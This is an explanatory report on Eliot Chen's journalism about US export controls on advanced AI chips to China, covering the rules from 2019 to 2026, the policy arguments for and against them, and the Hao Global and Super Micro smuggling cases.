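# Eliot Chen's reporting on Chinese chips and US export controls

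## Eliot Chen's chip reporting and the export controls it covers

Eliot Chen is a journalist who covered Chinese business and politics for The Wire China, an online magazine about China's economy and its global effects. Between October 2024 and April 2026, he wrote several articles about US attempts to limit China's access to advanced chips. The US mainly uses export controls, which require companies to get a government licence before selling certain goods, software or know-how abroad. It applied them to individual Chinese companies from 2019 and to the whole country from October 2022. Chen reported on the officials who designed the rules, the people accused of breaking them and, to a lesser extent, how Chinese firms adapted.

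### Career and articles

Chen grew up in Hong Kong and studied politics at Princeton. He worked as a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and at MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, before joining The Wire China as a staff writer in Toronto. By August 2026, The Wire China's profile of Chen listed him as a former staff writer and did not list a new employer.

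Besides chips, Chen covered electric cars, Indonesian nickel and scientific ties between the US and China. He was interested in Chinese industrial policy before he became a journalist. As a student at MacroPolo, he studied how official media covered Beijing's plan to lead advanced manufacturing. In *"Made in China 2025" Unmade?*, he concluded that their sudden silence about the plan was probably a response to the 2018 trade conflict. He wrote about the plan again in 2025.

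His main articles on chips, in order of date, are these:

- October 2024, *TSMC's Huawei Headache*: how the Chinese telecoms company Huawei may have obtained chips from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's leading contract chipmaker, despite US sanctions.
- December 2024, *Chinese AI Companies Are Catching Up Despite U.S. Restrictions*: why some experts put the leading Chinese AI models level with American ones.
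- March 2025, *Intel's Surprising Savior*, with Noah Berman: the Chinese chip investments of Lip-Bu Tan, then the new chief executive of Intel.
- April 2025, *Grading Day*: a sector-by-sector assessment of Made in China 2025.
- September 2025, *Walling Off China*, with Berman: how the Biden administration built its chip controls, and what became of them under Donald Trump.
- March 2026, *Chasing the Chip Smugglers*: a Houston shell company, Hao Global, that bought chips designed by the American firm Nvidia from the computer maker Lenovo, for buyers in China.
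- April 2026, *Inside Job*: the case against a senior executive of the server maker Super Micro, over alleged shipments to China that The Wire China's *The Case of Super Micro's Missing Nvidias* (2026) put at $2.5 billion.

An anonymous reader's index of the magazine, Personal Learnings' *The Wire China*, lists one more article under his name, from May 2025, about a bill that would require chipmakers to track where their processors end up. He wrote little about China's own manufacturers. The Intel article mentions Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the country's leading contract chipmaker, and AMEC, which makes chipmaking equipment, mainly as investments of Tan's.

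The magazine relies on subscriptions, and non-subscribers can read only the opening lines of the TSMC, December 2024 and Super Micro articles. Other outlets supply a little of the missing detail. Semafor's *China is catching up to US tech rivals* (2024) repeated The Wire China's reporting that Chinese AI firms had a large stockpile of chips, many good engineers, fierce competition at home and very cheap energy.

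### How he worked

*Walling Off China* is based on Berman and Chen's interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials from the Biden administration and both Trump administrations. Many asked for anonymity, either to discuss internal deliberations or because they feared reprisals. Berman and Chen often state how many people support a claim. Four people with knowledge of Joe Biden's instructions said he told his team to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China. Only one person said that the Commerce Department proposed, in 2023, to let Nvidia sell China a chip about as good as one the government was preparing to ban. Readers can use these counts to weigh the two claims, but they can't verify either one.

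The sourcing is also uneven. Several of the named sources had helped write the Biden rules. The Commerce Department and the White House did not respond, so the second Trump administration's side comes mostly from public statements and from people who had left or would not be named.

For the Hao Global story, Chen used a plea agreement, criminal complaints and other court files, then looked for the company behind the Hong Kong buyer, Fortune Global, which on paper belongs to one individual. Internet registration data showed that someone had set up Fortune Global's website with an email address from Shengda, a logistics company in Shenzhen. One of Fortune Global's suppliers had also called it a Shengda subsidiary in regulatory filings. After the magazine emailed Shengda for comment, Fortune Global's website and Shengda's English one went offline. This is good circumstantial evidence that Shengda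 controls Fortune Global, but it is weaker than an ownership record. The court files are also limited as evidence because they mostly present the prosecution's case. When Chen wrote, one man in the scheme had pleaded guilty, while two others had pleaded not guilty and were awaiting trial.

For the Intel article, Berman and Chen used WireScreen, a database of Chinese company ownership, to show that Tan's venture capital firm, Walden International, managed at least 4.7 billion yuan (about $650 million) for Chinese state bodies. That figure dates from 2022, and an unnamed person told them that Walden had since sold many of its Chinese holdings. The grades in *Grading Day*, by contrast, are the magazine's own judgements, each a word or two long. Its table marks the sector that includes chips as a failure, while in the text Chen calls China's progress in chips a mixed story.

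### What an AI chip is

A chip is a small piece of semiconductor, usually silicon, that can carry billions of tiny switches called transistors. An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its output improves. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition that a machine can do in parallel. An ordinary processor handles a few tasks at a time, each very quickly, while an AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 has thousands of small arithmetic units that work at once. Those units sit idle when data arrive too slowly, so manufacturers put stacked memory, called high-bandwidth memory, right beside the processor. Many AI chips grew out of graphics hardware, and the industry still calls them graphics processing units, or GPUs.

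Engineers link chips into clusters because no single chip is powerful enough to train a leading AI model. Compute is the total computing power available for training and running models. Leading AI companies need hundreds of thousands of chips to train their models, according to Chen. One order in the Hao Global case was for 2,400 chips at a total of $55.6 million, or roughly $23,000 a chip. At that price, 100,000 chips would cost $2.3 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. After training, a company also needs chips to run the model each time it answers a user.

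Washington's interest in these chips is partly military. The Department of Justice describes the H100 and its successor, the H200, as having both civilian and military applications in *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). Commerce Department officials have said their concerns about advanced AI include its use in weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

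The United States can restrict these chips because so few companies can make them. The legal survey *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023) explains that production takes up to two months and can involve thousands of steps, and that a single machine may cost more than $100 million. Only a handful of firms design high-end chips, write the design software, build the equipment or run the factories. American factories made just 12 percent of the world's semiconductors when the survey appeared, and none of the most advanced. But every high-end chip depended at some point on American technology, and the controls rely on that dependence.

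### From Huawei to the whole of China, 2019–2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces US export controls. In May 2019, under the first Trump administration, it added Huawei to the Entity List, the list of foreign organisations that may not receive US technology without a licence, citing Huawei's evasion of sanctions on Iran. The listing hurt Huawei less than officials had promised. Gregory Allen of CSIS told Berman and Chen that suppliers argued that goods that never shipped from the United States were not American exports.

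The government closed that gap in 2020 with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. If a factory in Taiwan uses American machines or software to make a chip for Huawei, the chip needs an American licence even if it never enters the United States. TSMC then stopped taking new orders from Huawei, as Fortune (2024) reported. In December 2020 BIS also put SMIC on the Entity List for supporting China's military modernisation.

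Washington had targeted named companies until the Biden administration began targeting a technology. In August 2022 officials privately told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell China its A100 and H100 chips, and on 7 October BIS announced the full rule. According to the legal survey, BIS added advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment to its list of controlled goods, with a presumption that it would refuse licences for China. It also required licences for other items if the seller knew they were going to a Chinese supercomputer or to certain chip factories. New versions of the foreign direct product rule covered goods made outside the United States. The October rule also barred American citizens and companies from helping China to develop or produce certain chips without a licence, including by servicing machines already in place. Many American executives and engineers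 in the Chinese industry soon resigned or changed posts.

The US controls still had a weak point. Dutch and Japanese firms make some chipmaking machines that no American company can replace, and they might learn to build them without American parts. By the end of January 2023 both governments had agreed to adopt their own controls, though Berman and Chen found that the American rules stayed stricter throughout.

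### Tightening, October 2023 to January 2025

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023, BIS changed the criteria to cover both chips and extended the restrictions to overseas facilities of companies headquartered in China.

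In December 2024 BIS limited China's access to high-bandwidth memory, which fast processors need to be of much use for AI. It also applied the foreign direct product rule to advanced chipmaking equipment made anywhere in the world, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands. A separate rule, issued after news that TSMC might have unknowingly made chips for Huawei, requires contract chipmakers to presume that an advanced chip falls under the AI chip controls unless they can show otherwise. Earlier rules let them rely more on what the customer declared.

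The last major Biden measure was the AI diffusion rule, published on 15 January 2025. It imposed a worldwide licence requirement for AI chips because officials feared diversion, which means sending a controlled product to a buyer or country other than the one declared. Nvidia publicly attacked the rule, and the new Trump administration announced its repeal in May 2025. BIS never enforced the rule but did not formally remove it from the regulations until November 2026.

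### The H20 and H200 decisions of 2025

By then Nvidia had designed another chip for China, the H20, to stay within the 2023 limits. Earlier in 2025 the Trump administration banned the sale in China of the H20 and a comparable chip from Advanced Micro Devices (AMD). In August it reversed the ban in return for 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. When Berman and Chen wrote in September, no rule yet required the payment, and BIS had approved licences that let Nvidia ship some H20s without paying.

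The US loosened some export controls but tightened others. On 29 August, BIS issued a rule requiring Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix to obtain individual licences for equipment they send to their Chinese subsidiaries. BIS also put a similar restriction on TSMC.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, for a 25 percent fee. PC Gamer's *The US gov shut down a $160 million smuggling operation* (2025) noted that the H100 was still banned. Prosecutors made the Hao Global case public the same day, and Chen opened his article with the coincidence because many of the chips in the case were H200s.

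### The rules of November 2026

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the newest rule, came after Chen had left the magazine. The Bureau of Industry and Security released it on 15 November 2026, and it took effect on publication four days later, followed by a 60-day public comment period. The rule uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" throughout, in line with an executive order.

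Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports.

The new rule also covers remote access, through which a Chinese company can train a model on rented computers in a foreign data centre without any chip entering China. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that supplies significant amounts of compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS will judge applications case by case. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. The requirement doesn't cover commercial recommender systems, which shops and social media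 companies use to choose what to show their users.

The rule also narrows the ways a contract chipmaker can overcome the presumption that an advanced chip is controlled. The industry had expected only some of these changes, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

The BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, not the bureau itself, with writing the rule. This is consistent with Berman and Chen's reporting a year earlier, in which three people said the administration was sidelining the bureau. On the day of the release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued on television against a bipartisan bill to tighten the controls further, saying "We have all the rules we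 need" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Lutnick joins Trump's China trip as Congress moves to tighten chip curbs*). The bill also covers chipmaking equipment, and Bloomberg reported at the time that it could pass within weeks.

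## The case for strict controls, the case against them, and their use in trade talks

Bessent's argument against the new bill in November 2026 was about how far the controls should go, but American officials have also disagreed about what the controls are for. Berman and Chen's *Walling Off China* traces that disagreement from the origins of the 2022 policy into Trump's second term. Some of the officials they interviewed want the US to keep as large a lead in AI as possible. Nvidia and its allies in government say that broad controls mostly hurt American companies. Trump has also used the controls to bargain for Chinese concessions.

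### How the 2022 policy began

The policy grew out of work at two research bodies, including the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to study how AI could strengthen national security. Chris McGuire, who led research there, told Berman and Chen that the commission's staff saw a chokepoint in the chip supply chain. They had learned from the first Trump administration's campaign against Huawei that the government had the legal tools to use it. In 2021 the commission recommended export controls on China in a 750-page report to Congress.

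The other was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that Jason Matheny then led. Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-wrote reports there urging the US and its allies to restrict both chips and chipmaking equipment. By 2021 all three had joined the Biden administration, along with Matheny and McGuire, and several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of what followed. The group started with equipment, then added AI chips and used the foreign direct product rule to stop foreign companies from filling the gap. With only one of the two bans, China could still have obtained chips by either making or buying them.

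Biden told his team to keep the controls narrow. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called this a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a few technologies. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, argues that the controls have since grown to cover large parts of the chip and computing industries (Triolo, in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*).

Biden had approved the plan by early 2022, but talks with Japan and the Netherlands were slow, and the administration eventually went ahead without these allies. Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. In August, China held large military exercises around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited the island. A former official told Berman and Chen that the exercises made the controls more urgent but were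 not the reason for them.

### The case for the largest possible lead

Three weeks before the October 2022 rule, Sullivan said the US had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" over China in technologies such as chips, because staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough. The older aim let China buy better chips each time American technology advanced, but under Sullivan's the limit can stay fixed while the gap grows. Sullivan told Berman and Chen that frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) will bring military and intelligence advantages that America should never surrender, and that strong controls should not be negotiable.

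Liza Tobin, who worked on China at the National Security Council under both Trump and Biden, explained why even limited sales worry this camp. She considers chips China's biggest constraint in AI. Beijing wants to make its own but can't yet make enough advanced ones, so she expects it to use American chips to supply its AI companies until Chinese factories catch up and it no longer needs imports. Nvidia, by contrast, expects sales to keep China dependent.

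Khan's argument is about the number of chips China could buy. In August 2025 Trump said he might let Nvidia sell China a version of its next chip, the B300, with 30 to 50 percent of its performance removed. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, calculated that even a B300 at half strength would beat the H100 and far exceed the limits set in 2023. Khan added that Chinese companies could make up for the missing performance by buying more chips. In a cluster, two half-strength chips can do roughly the work of one full-strength chip, though they need somewhat more electricity, space and networking. Limiting each chip's performance therefore does little to restrain total compute unless something also limits the number of chips. Khan said unlimited sales of weakened B300s would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy".

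Legal sales on that scale had not happened by early 2026. Trump allowed the older H200 instead, and in January BIS began to review applications for it case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Nvidia disclosed in its annual report the next month that it had a licence to ship small amounts to particular Chinese customers but had not yet earned any revenue under it.

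The strict view has support in both parties. Phenomenal World (2025) reported that after the H20 decision, security experts and former officials from Trump's first administration wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, calling the decision a strategic misstep. As recently as that March, when the administration asked for comments on its AI strategy, no major technology company had suggested giving China access to leading American AI hardware.

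### The case against broad controls

Nvidia told Berman and Chen that the Biden controls had weakened American leadership, cost the public billions of dollars in tax revenue and "enriched Huawei". Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have a reason to buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on better chips. American firms lose revenue that would have paid for research. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* also stresses this loss.

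David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, applied similar reasoning to the rest of the world. He wanted to stop illegal diversion to China but thought the AI diffusion rule blocked legitimate sales elsewhere. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the rule at the Defense Department, acknowledged that more American technology abroad means more chances for it to reach China, but that more restrictions leave more of the market open to Chinese companies.

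It is hard to tell from Nvidia's sales how much the controls have cost the company. Berman and Chen report that its revenue from China almost tripled from 2022 to 2024, while China's share of total revenue fell from 21 to 13 percent. The falling share doesn't measure the cost of the controls, because total revenue grew nearly fivefold, and faster growth elsewhere would have lowered China's share anyway.

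Later figures show a clearer loss. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, from the same annual report, sorts revenue by the location of each customer's headquarters, so its numbers don't match the earlier ones. Revenue from customers based in China and Hong Kong fell from $25.0 billion in the year to January 2025, or 19 percent of the total, to $19.7 billion the following year, or 9 percent. Washington began to require licences for the H20 during that second year. Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus H20 stock and purchase commitments in the quarter when the requirement began.

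Still, Nvidia has grown very fast without China. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, about twice the figure a year earlier. Its forecast for the next quarter assumed no sales of data-centre processors to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). AI chips are also scarce, so Nvidia can probably find other buyers for many of the chips China doesn't buy. This weakens the claim about research budgets more than the claim about Huawei, which depends on who supplies China.

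Nvidia lobbied hard against the controls. Five people told Berman and Chen that in private meetings its representatives dismissed supporters of the controls as dumb or uninformed. Samuel Hammond, an economist at a right-leaning think tank, said Nvidia asked him for a meeting within an hour after he published a critical report on smuggling. A former senior Commerce official thought the company might have had more influence over where the government set the limits if it had not opposed all limits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could go directly to President Trump. Two analysts recognised the company's talking points when Trump called the H20 "obsolete".

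The three largest American makers of chipmaking equipment took a softer approach. They argued that the rules put them at a disadvantage to foreign rivals, but they cooperated enough to persuade many officials that targeted rules would work. One person familiar with those discussions said this approach let the companies keep doing a great deal of business in China, and that allowing that business may have been a mistake.

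Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, belongs only partly in this camp. In December 2024 she called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand", and her department had reportedly favoured letting Nvidia sell a stronger chip in 2023. But she supported tightening the controls in other ways that year, including extending them to Chinese companies' overseas facilities. She also pushed allies to match American rules and, according to one person familiar with the talks, was willing to threaten them. She seems to have doubted that controls could stop China, but still thought them worth having.

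Some outside critics hold a similar position. The CSIS analysis supports keeping the most advanced technology from China, but predicts that controls will only delay China unless the US also spends more on research and manufacturing. It also predicts that controls will work better on equipment, which is heavy and needs regular maintenance, than on chips, which are small and easy to hide. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) again argues that controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting lead. In *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) call the current system the worst of both worlds, because technology leaks to China while American firms lose some of their incentive to invest.

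### Controls as something to trade

In May 2025 the Trump administration restricted exports of chip-design software to China in retaliation for China's suspension of rare earth exports. Manufacturers need these metals for powerful magnets, among other things. Washington lifted the restrictions in July, after Beijing agreed to resume some sales. As a bargain, this worked for the US, which regained some of its rare earth supply by giving up a two-month-old control.

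In an analysis of the thinking behind such deals, CEPA, a Washington think tank, says the White House assumes that China's technological rise can be shaped but not stopped, while Congress still believes in denying China the technology. If the White House is right, the controls will lose their force anyway, so it makes sense to trade them while they still have value.

The H20 deal brought in much less. Nvidia's February 2026 annual report listed only about $60 million in sales under the new licences, so the government's 15 percent share would have been about $9 million even if Nvidia had paid it in full. H20 sales had been $4.6 billion in the quarter when the licence requirement began. A Trump official defended the decision to Berman and Chen by saying that the H20 had needed no licence under Biden and now did. Former Biden officials replied that they would have banned it in time.

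Dean Ball, a main author of Trump's AI Action Plan who left government in August 2025, said the controls had never really been about the Chinese military. "That's a nice lie people in DC have told themselves," he said. He argued that the army will use AI if it wants to, with or without the H20, so the real contest is over ordinary business and consumer uses. He may be right that a ban on one chip won't stop an army that needs relatively few. But that doesn't show that the Biden officials were insincere, and Sullivan's argument is about who has the best AI overall, which matters to both armies and companies.

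Matt Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS under Biden, objected to bargaining over the controls at all. China has long said that the US uses export controls for economic leverage, and American officials have always denied it. Trading the controls away makes that denial harder to believe. It could also weaken support among US allies. Kazuto Suzuki of the University of Tokyo told Berman and Chen that Japan adopted its controls mainly to keep China from developing military AI, and accepted lost profits to avoid a conflict with Washington. Japan has less reason to accept those losses if Washington is willing to trade away its own controls.

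Some officials doubted that there was a strategy and said Trump was filling a gap left by the departure of specialists. He had fired David Feith, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, in April 2025, and the administration later closed Feith's directorate. BIS lost at least 30 percent of the staff who handle export control policy and licence applications, through resignations and cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency. Berman and Chen give no source for that figure. With fewer staff, BIS approved licences very slowly and tens of thousands of applications piled up, which also kept chips and tools from Chinese companies. The administration had proposed a 59 percent increase in the bureau's funding, but Congress had not yet agreed to it.

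### Where the argument stood in December 2026

By then Congress was moving towards stricter controls. At a hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, and its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, both attacked the flow of advanced chips to China (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), McGuire expected Congress to pass three measures by the end of the year. One would restrict sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B300, to China for at least 18 months.

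The two sides had also begun to argue about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, a Rhodium Group note from 2 December, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds write that the AI company Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think this process could soon give the leader a decisive advantage. Huang and others expect progress at a more ordinary pace, and think tighter controls would only push China to become self-reliant sooner.

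Goujon and Reynolds estimated how many times more compute the US would have than Chinese companies under two policies. In one, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large US cloud providers. In the other, the government enforces the rules on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences.

| US policy | Lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
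|---|---|---|---|
| Rent to China through US cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement gives the US a larger lead in every column. But if Huang is right that strict controls are what make Chinese production grow quickly, the lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. Even then, people who expect a decisive moment around 2027 have good reason to prefer strict controls, while those who expect slower progress have more reason to worry about what China builds in response. Goujon and Reynolds think the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

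Much of the disagreement depends on facts that remain uncertain, such as the amount of smuggling. McGuire complained that Huang's testimony had not established how many chips reached China. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that China has received enough restricted Nvidia chips to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. If smuggling is that common, past results are weak evidence of what well-enforced controls would do, though they may reveal a lot about how hard enforcement is.

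Estimates of China's own production also differ widely, even within the Trump administration, where Lutnick and Sacks gave conflicting accounts. In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) expected China to be able to print millions of high-end dies in 2026. A die is a single piece of silicon, and some AI chips use two, so there would be fewer finished chips than dies. Because China would make those dies on several hundred lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, Fedasiuk and Torres want tighter limits on buying, upgrading and servicing the machines. Critics could instead take such output as proof that controls have failed.

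It is also unclear how much a shortage of chips slows Chinese AI. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, judged that the US and its allies dominate semiconductors but are only level with China in AI models. An article in Lawfare treats the narrowing gap as evidence that the controls backfired. Bloomfield and Gordon, however, point out that American chips helped Chinese developers catch up, so their progress doesn't show how well they would do without those chips.

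## Whether smuggling defeats the controls

Both sides of the policy argument depend on a guess about how many banned chips reach China. In 2026 Chen investigated two cases that show how the trade works. In each case one man has pleaded guilty, but much of the rest is still only alleged.

### Hao Global and Lenovo

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, owned the Houston shell company Hao Global. According to his plea agreement, he initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips from Lenovo for about $160 million. Two unnamed Chinese companies paid him through intermediaries across Asia. Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. They pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export in October 2025, as part of a Department of Justice investigation called Operation Gatekeeper.

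In The Wire China, Chen follows two orders. In October 2024 Hsu bought 60 baseboards from Lenovo for $10.8 million. A baseboard is a circuit board that connects up to eight AI chips, so the order included at most 480 H100s. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the chips were for an American user, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the baseboards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and on to Hong Kong. This is the only shipment Chen traces all the way to China.

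The second order was about five times as large. In January 2025 Fortune Global, the Hong Kong logistics company, wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same sum as a deposit on 300 baseboards with 2,400 chips. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the user. BIS agents stopped the first part of the order in Atlanta in February. CyberScoop reported that the shipment's information was wrong.

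Hsu then turned to a network of warehouses around New York. Prosecutors allege that Fanyue Gong, who ran a small IT company in the city, used a group chat to direct warehouse workers to cover Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". Investigators found five cases in which chips passed through these warehouses. They say the smugglers then sent the chips to Canada as "adapters", probably on the way to China. More than one shipment may therefore have reached China, but the Justice Department's announcement doesn't include a count.

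In early May 2025 someone told agents about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. An undercover agent watched workers relabel chips there on 12 May, and agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. The smugglers thought thieves had taken the equipment. A person linked to Fortune Global offered the undercover agent $1 million for its return, provided a team could inspect it first.

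Prosecutors allege that Benlin Yuan organised that inspection. Yuan was co-chief executive of Asiacom Americas, a Virginia company that installs and manages data centres. Agents watched on camera as the inspectors compared the boxes with photographs of the original labels. The ransom then arrived in a government-controlled bank account, and agents detained the goods when the smugglers came back with three trucks. Yuan is charged with conspiring to violate export control law and Gong with conspiring to smuggle. Both have pleaded not guilty.

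The court papers named Fortune Global as a buyer. Chen connected it to Shengda, the Shenzhen logistics company, through the website registration and the supplier's filings. The criminal complaint against Yuan also supports the connection, because it describes a group chat in which representatives of both companies discussed recovering the chips. Two senior employees of Asiacom's Beijing parent were also in the chat. Chen found in the parent's accounts that Shengda had been one of the parent's main suppliers as recently as 2022.

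The parent company installs data centres for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. That doesn't show who would have used the chips, and prosecutors had not charged Shengda or the parent when Chen wrote. But if the complaint is accurate, some of the people involved worked professionally with data-centre equipment.

Nobody has accused Lenovo of taking part. The company told The Wire China that it had made a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity and paperwork. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked whether Lenovo should have checked more carefully. His question is fair because a sale inside the United States needs no export licence and the seller's own checks are often the main safeguard. Another vendor, in Massachusetts, sent two of the consignments that reached the New Jersey warehouse.

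Trump's decision to allow H200 sales then complicated the prosecution. In June 2026 a judge in a Houston chip-smuggling case, apparently this one, ordered prosecutors to give the defence private White House communications about the new policy. He had indicated that he would dismiss the case if they refused, according to Bloomberg's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). Later that month he withdrew the order and postponed the trial, according to Bloomberg's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). The new policy doesn't make the earlier exports legal, because they took place without a licence and H200 sales to China still need one. But a jury may now be harder to persuade that the chips were a threat.

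### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro, with conspiring to divert the company's servers to China. They also charged Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor they describe as a "fixer".

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged method. Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled them in the United States and delivered them through Taiwan. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

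The defendants allegedly set out thousands of dummies, non-working copies of the servers, where the real ones were supposed to be, to satisfy Super Micro's compliance team. Cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial numbers on some of the dummies to prepare them for a Commerce Department inspection. The Wire China's newsletter, in its summary of Chen's article, places the front company in the US, but the indictment places it in Southeast Asia.

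The front company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that "massive quantities" of them went to China over that period, but they do not allege that every server did. They specify at least $510 million worth, all of which went there within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

In *Inside Job*, Chen reports that the front company accounted for one in every 20 dollars that Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025. He begins with a video from November 2024 in which the founder of a Beijing startup incubator shows his followers a board of H200s and says they are part of a batch of 200 that had just arrived (The Wire China). The video doesn't tie those chips to Super Micro, but it suggests that some people in China saw little need to hide banned hardware.

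In May, Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) identified the front company as a Bangkok firm important to Thailand's national AI effort, and named Alibaba as one of several final customers. Bloomberg attributed this to unnamed people familiar with the matter. The indictment charges only Liaw, Chang and Sun.

Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, but it doesn't settle what Liaw knew or did. The court has moved Liaw's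 trial from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). Super Micro is not a defendant, as it noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), and it has since cut ties with all three men.

### How many chips

Prosecutors usually describe these cases in dollars, which are a poor measure of computing power. At the price in Hao Global's second order, about $23,000 a chip, $2.5 billion would buy roughly 109,000 chips. The true number is probably lower, because the front company bought complete servers, which cost more than baseboards, and some of the servers held newer, more expensive chips. The table therefore also uses an assumed price of $40,000 a chip, only to show how much the estimate depends on the price. Neither Chen nor the prosecutors made these calculations.

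| Alleged transactions | Value | Chips at $23,000 each | Chips at $40,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the front company's purchases from Super Micro, 2024–2025 | $2.5 billion | 109,000 | 63,000 |
| Super Micro servers diverted to China, April–May 2025 | $510 million | 22,000 | 13,000 |
| Servers in a separate California case | $300 million | 13,000 | 7,500 |

The California case became public in October 2026, when agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles (Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026)).

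Lennart Heim, by then an independent analyst, told The Wire China that schemes like Hao Global's were unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 or even a million chips that frontier AI needs. Even if all of Hao Global's 7,000 chips had arrived, they would have filled only 7 percent of a 100,000-chip cluster. Heim spoke before prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges. The front company's purchases in that case could have filled most of a 100,000-chip cluster if nearly all the servers had gone to one customer, but Bloomberg's sources say there were several.

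Smaller numbers of smuggled chips can still matter. Heim said they may go to research institutes or military users, who generally run simulations on smaller clusters. Nvidia disputes the claim about military users. It told Chen that China has more than enough domestic chips for its armed forces, "with millions to spare", and pointed to official guidelines and tenders that favour Chinese chips such as Huawei's. Those documents are better evidence of what the army is supposed to buy than of what every military laboratory uses. The buyers who sent Hsu more than $50 million evidently didn't think Chinese chips were good enough for their purposes.

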